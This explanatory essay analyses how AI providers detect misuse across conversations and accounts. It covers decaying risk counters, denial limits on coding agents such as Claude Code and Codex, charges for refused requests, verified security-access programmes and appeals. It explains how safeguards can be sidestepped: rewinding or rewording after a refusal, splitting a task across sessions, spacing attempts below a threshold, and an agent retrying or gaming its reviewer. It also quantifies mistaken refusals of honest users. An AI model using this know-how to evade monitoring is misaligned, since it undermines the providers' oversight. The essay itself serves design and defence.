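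Customers may learn little about why a pattern-based system blocked them. In May 2026, someone using free start-up credits complained on Microsoft's question forum that the service had blocked them and that they would have to pay for support to challenge it. Microsoft (2026) replied that its abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the account's resource because of unusual behaviour, and that the block was intentional. The exchange doesn't establish whether the block was a mistake.

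Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups conversations from many users by topic, which the company has used to find coordinated misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic then uses hierarchical summaries to examine individual users in more depth. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), it also compares signs of abuse, such as sudden spikes in activity, with an account's typical usage. If it finds a pattern of violations, it may issue a warning or, in severe cases, close the account.

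Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention, so some of this remains possible. It could count an account's flags, but it couldn't look for a common purpose behind requests that were never flagged. OpenAI is trying to address this limitation with Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August, according to Axios.

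Resellers are a problem for all account-level methods. Microsoft analyses abuse for each resource, the unit through which a customer connects to the service. If an app serves 10,000 people through one resource, one person's behaviour counts towards a pattern that could get everyone cut off. Microsoft has also offered a feature that ranks individual users by an abuse score, but it works only if the customer sends an identifier for each user. Anthropic also lets API customers send user IDs, which it recommends hashing, so that it can trace a violation to one person.

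User IDs work well when the reseller is honest and wants to keep its service running. But because the reseller assigns the IDs, they are worthless if it is complicit in the misuse, as the platform behind the chikungunya request was. A log of rewinds would help somewhat in such cases. Four wordings of a request that branch from the same turn almost certainly come from one person, so the provider could count them together without an ID. It still couldn't link them to that person's next conversation.

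Shared accounts within a company raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One colleague may study malware while another writes software for sending bulk email, and their combined record may look like one person's plan to spread malware. A log of rewinds would help only if it also recorded who ran each session, and separate logins would help more.

Monitoring can protect customers whose accounts are stolen. Anthropic reports that thieves have misused enterprise customers' credentials and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Its planned safeguards for these customers analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The thief's activity still leaves flags on the victim's account. If the log includes abandoned branches, the victim can establish more precisely what the thief tried to do, but they need login records to prove that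 someone else was using the account.

A log of rewinds would most help professionals whose work resembles misuse. A reviewer could use it to check whether one harmless file caused all of a security researcher's flags, or whether each rewording only added an honest explanation. The log would be less useful for reviewing flags from a detector such as Magnet, which is designed to ignore explanations.

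Published enforcement figures don't measure how often account-level decisions are wrong. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals (about 3% of bans) and reversed 1,500 bans (about 4% of appeals). Many of the banned accounts may have been fake ones whose owners would never appeal, and some people with a good case may have opened another account instead. The figures also don't separate bans based on patterns across sessions from those based on a single serious violation.

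### People who were never flagged

Searching for divided tasks means analysing everyone's conversations, including those of people who have never been flagged. Providers limit human review. Microsoft allows its reviewers to read prompts and replies only if its system has flagged them or they are part of a potentially abusive pattern. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that human review of unflagged traffic could raise privacy concerns. Anthropic restricts access to its summaries in the same way as it restricts access to the original conversations.

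A program still examines everyone's conversations, but designs differ in how much they keep. Brown and colleagues' design stores suspicious-looking contexts in a cluster and can discard the rest. Magnet needs a lasting inventory for every user, including those who have done nothing wrong. A short list of components reveals less than a full transcript, but an entry such as "chemical synthesis instructions" could be damaging if it leaked or reached a court.

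Microsoft lets approved customers with highly sensitive data opt out of storage and human review for abuse monitoring, but it may still run automated checks as requests arrive. It warns that opting out may make detection less accurate.

A provider that only wants to catch repeated attempts can intrude much less on users' privacy. It can wait for a flag, then compare the flagged request with other branches of the same conversation and perhaps with the account's other flagged requests, without searching the conversations of people who have no flags. A log of rewinds makes this narrower search possible. The log also keeps text that users thought they had removed, so a provider could reasonably delete abandoned branches early if none of their requests were flagged.

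The wider search will sometimes be necessary, because a careful attacker who splits a task across sessions or accounts produces no flag to start from. It is easiest to justify for harms on the scale of biological weapons or major intrusions, where missing one case could do more harm than examining a great many harmless ones. For spam or policy disputes about ordinary software, a provider would struggle to explain why it needs to compare everyone's conversations.

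## Counters, charges and verified access

A provider can give a flag a lasting effect without searching everyone's conversations. It can keep a score for each account, charge for the refused request, or adjust its safeguards based on who the user is. None of these depends on the text in the context window, so a rewind doesn't undo them.

### A score that fades

A risk counter rises with each flag and falls as time passes. If *R* is the score after the last flag, Δ*t* the time since then and *h* the half-life, a new flag of weight *w* changes the score to

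*R*′ = *R* · 2^(−Δ*t*/*h*) + *w*

A provider could weight a flag for biological weapons more heavily than one for spam, and give no weight to a second flag on the same file. The counter requires storing only the score and the time of the last flag, so the provider doesn't need to keep any conversations to run it.

Suppose the half-life is 24 hours, every flag has a weight of 1, and a person reviews any account that scores above 2.5. A developer with one mistaken flag stays well below the threshold, and a week later their score is below 0.01. A user who gets five flags 15 minutes apart crosses the threshold at the third, even if they rewind after each one.

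| Pattern of flags | Highest score | Score a day after the last flag |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Five in an hour | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| One a day for several weeks | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Two a day for several weeks | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The counter works less well for people whose honest work resembles misuse. A security researcher who is mistakenly flagged twice a day would cross the threshold on the fourth flag, a day and a half after the first. Someone who retries a forbidden request once a day would never cross it. If the half-life were a week, that person would cross it on the third flag, but so would a researcher who is mistakenly flagged once a day, because their records would be identical. A long half-life therefore makes most sense for the most serious harms, and crossing the threshold should lead to a review rather than a ban.

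### Limits on denials in coding agents

Some coding agents already use simple counters, but they count the agent's blocked actions, not the user's refused requests. Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and resumes once the user approves the action. According to Anthropic, users can't change these limits, and the total lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches its limit. Until then, an old block counts as much as a recent one.

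Under a literal reading of this rule, a rewind doesn't lower the total, since the user stays in the same session. However, Anthropic doesn't mention rewinds in the rule or the count in its guide to rewinding. Clearing or forking the conversation starts a new session, so the count presumably restarts from zero.

Limits that the user sets in conversation are less durable because the classifier rereads them from the transcript at every check. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to push code, but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the instruction. Rewinding past it would presumably do the same. Users who need a guarantee can add a deny rule to their settings, which are stored outside the conversation.

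Mistaken blocks alone should rarely reach the 20-block total. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for an earlier classifier on 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff. At that rate, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls. Mistakes aren't independent, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's servers may block every attempt to reach them. Three mistaken blocks in a row are therefore more likely than the one-in-16-million chance calculated by assuming independence.

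Anthropic describes the limits as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to get the same outcome. But when an agent reaches a limit, Claude Code leaves the decision to a person, who may judge less accurately than the classifier. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers in an artificial project may be more careless than developers protecting their own work, and a prompt that follows repeated blocks may get more attention than a routine one. Even so, a person's approval is weak evidence that the earlier blocks were mistakes.

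The limit now has little effect on unattended runs. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a false alarm no longer ends an overnight job, but a misbehaving agent can keep trying.

| Tool | Limit on denials | What the count covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 in a row or 20 in total | One session | The tool asks the user to approve actions |
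| Codex | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | One turn | The tool stops the turn |
| Cursor | None stated | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The Codex limits come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The count of denials decays because old ones drop out of the 50-review window as new reviews come in. The count covers only one turn, so a new prompt presumably starts from zero whether or not the user has rewound. OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials partly to discourage it from gaming the reviewer. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after a denial more than half the time, so most denials don't lead to a stop. A user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and may deny it again.

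Cursor's *Run Modes* gives no numerical limit on retries after a block. The agent can try another approach, and if it decides the blocked action still makes sense, Cursor asks the user. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Interruptions are therefore rare, but without a count, the agent decides when to stop trying and ask.

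### Charging for a refusal

Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It charges the model's normal rates for refusals related to biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of hidden reasoning. Refusals for cybersecurity and general harms are free unless they arrive partway through a reply. Anthropic charges when the classifier refuses, so rewinding afterwards doesn't cancel the charge.

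Whether such a charge is fair depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful and the classifier catches 900 of them.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests charged | Honest requests charged | Honest share of charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |

The charge falls mainly on misusers at the lowest rate, but at the highest it is in effect a tax on legitimate work in a sensitive subject. This is a good reason not to charge for cybersecurity refusals, where mistaken flags seem to be more common.

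Anthropic tells developers that its criterion is a low volume of false positives, but tells users of its apps that it is based on the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. A category can have a low volume of false positives because few people ask about the subject, so the charge would be fair to those who do ask only if the rate among them is low.

Reports from June give some reason for caution about two of the three categories. Silicon Canals reported that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider had triggered Fable 5's biology classifier with questions that had no plausible link to biosecurity. When Anthropic made its safeguards on AI development visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic's measurements are from September, so the classifiers may have improved by then. Anthropic also says it may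 change the list of billed categories as it keeps measuring.

In the third category, even a correct flag can fall on an honest developer. Many developers ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer, and Anthropic lists this among the common causes of refusals for extracting reasoning. The wording may be in a template that the software sends with every request, so a developer who runs it on 10,000 documents overnight could end up with 10,000 charges and no answers. These flags would not necessarily count as false positives, because the classifier would have applied its rule correctly each time.

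The charge also depends on the length of the request, not on how dangerous it is. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million input tokens, with no discount for caching, an agent's refused request of 200,000 tokens would cost the sender $1, and a refused question of 1,000 tokens would cost half a cent. The AI lab that tried more than 12,000 techniques for extracting Claude's reasoning would have paid about $60 for that many 1,000-token requests. Ten million would cost $50,000, which might stop an individual but not a well-funded company.

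Someone who rewinds three times to find a wording that passes would pay about two cents, so the charge can deter only very large automated searches, as Anthropic's stated purpose implies. A request limit may slow a search more. Refused requests count against a customer's limit even when they are free, so 12,000 attempts at 50 requests a minute would take four hours.

A fairer version would combine the charge with a counter. If an account's first few refusals each month were free, most people with an occasional false alarm would pay nothing, and someone running thousands of attempts would still pay for nearly all of them. The provider would also need to count 10,000 refusals caused by one faulty template as a single mistake.

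### Access for verified users

Verifying users is meant to prevent false alarms. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak let approved people do security work with fewer refusals. Anthropic says its programme went from one level of access to three in October. OpenAI has two levels.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
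| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised assessments and vulnerability research |

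Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and red teams do the same while imitating a real adversary. Their requests can look exactly like an attacker's, but verification lets the provider know who is asking.

Some conduct stays prohibited for everyone. Anthropic's list includes denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference, physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI forbids work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test, and doesn't let approved customers share their access. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients.

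Verification could greatly benefit users who are flagged often. If it cut a researcher's false-positive rate from 5% per turn to 0.5%, they would have to rewind about once every 200 turns instead of once every 20. Repeated flags would then also be better evidence of misuse, because fewer honest users would get them.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Anthropic's target used to be seven business days. It is now two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though demand is delaying Red Team approvals.

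Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data in return for fewer blocks, so that it can watch for misuse. This is sensible, because a safeguard that stops fewer requests needs better records of the ones it lets through. Customers already exempt from its retention rule for the Fable or Mythos models may keep zero data retention. A verified account is also more valuable to a thief, which is probably why members of Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days and, from December 15, can't use long-lived keys at all.

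The programmes leave out many people who get false alarms. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need verification for everyday secure development, but users reported being blocked while installing firmware and asking about Git hooks, which is roughly that kind of work. The firmware developer might qualify through an employer, since Anthropic suggests Defense Access for developers who do "security-adjacent work". A hobbyist with ten circuit boards would have a weaker case. Verification in cybersecurity doesn't affect other safeguards, so a biologist needs Anthropic's separate life sciences programme, which is for organisations.

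### Individuals and small firms

At the lowest tier, applying can be easier for an individual than for a company. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, while a company must also supply its registration number. OpenAI asks more of individuals. It says they must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check, use stricter account security and have an approved physical security key. The programme isn't available in every region.

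The gap is much wider above that tier. An independent penetration tester can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their record. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent client work.

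Model access widens the gap further. Daybreak Blue, the only OpenAI tier open to individual applicants, doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Daybreak Red. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes give AI companies a new kind of power by letting them help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

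When an organisation applies for access, its record is not the only thing that can count against it. Anthropic says it also considers the legal environment in which the organisation operates, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. If an approved company puts more people in its higher-tier workspaces than the limit allows, every workspace loses access until the company is back within the limit.

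These rules make sense for tools that could damage a power grid, but less so as the main remedy for false alarms, because people who can't get verified often have no support team to call. A provider that offers verification to companies still needs an easy way for everyone else to recover, which for now mostly means rewinding the conversation.

### Trust signals and appeals

Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards for some users without requiring them to apply. It says its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 include "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but it doesn't define these signals. They might include an account's age, payment history or past flags. A simple version would vary the blocking threshold by account, so that a request with a risk score of 0.6 is allowed on a trusted account but blocked on a new one.

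Such a signal would survive a rewind, so it would be useful against repeated attempts, but it would also carry old mistakes into new conversations. A toxicologist who has been mistakenly flagged several times might get a stricter threshold, which would produce more mistaken flags and lower their standing again. A provider could prevent this loop by letting flags expire, excluding those a reviewer has overturned, and comparing specialists with others in the same field.

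Users have few ways to challenge these decisions. They can report a mistaken block, but Anthropic's billing rules for refusals don't mention refunds for mistakes. Applicants rejected for verification can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

OpenAI's process is harder to contest. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals after a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised, but the affected users, who had already gone through its checks, still had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

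Hidden scores make appeals even harder, because users can't dispute a record they don't know exists. When Anthropic replaced its invisible safeguards on Fable 5 in June, it told users in a statement quoted by Willison, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." The same principle applies to trust signals, which can affect a user's results just as much.

Full disclosure of a risk counter's half-life and threshold would let a misuser space out their attempts to stay below the threshold. Claude Code and Codex can publish their limits on denials more safely, because those limits restrain an agent that is supposed to be working for the user.

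A provider could keep the formula private and still show users each flag on their account, with its category, date and expiry date. Someone misusing the service would learn little from this, since they have usually already seen each refusal. An honest user could work out that a single blocklist caused three flags in a row, explain it once and ask a reviewer to remove all three.
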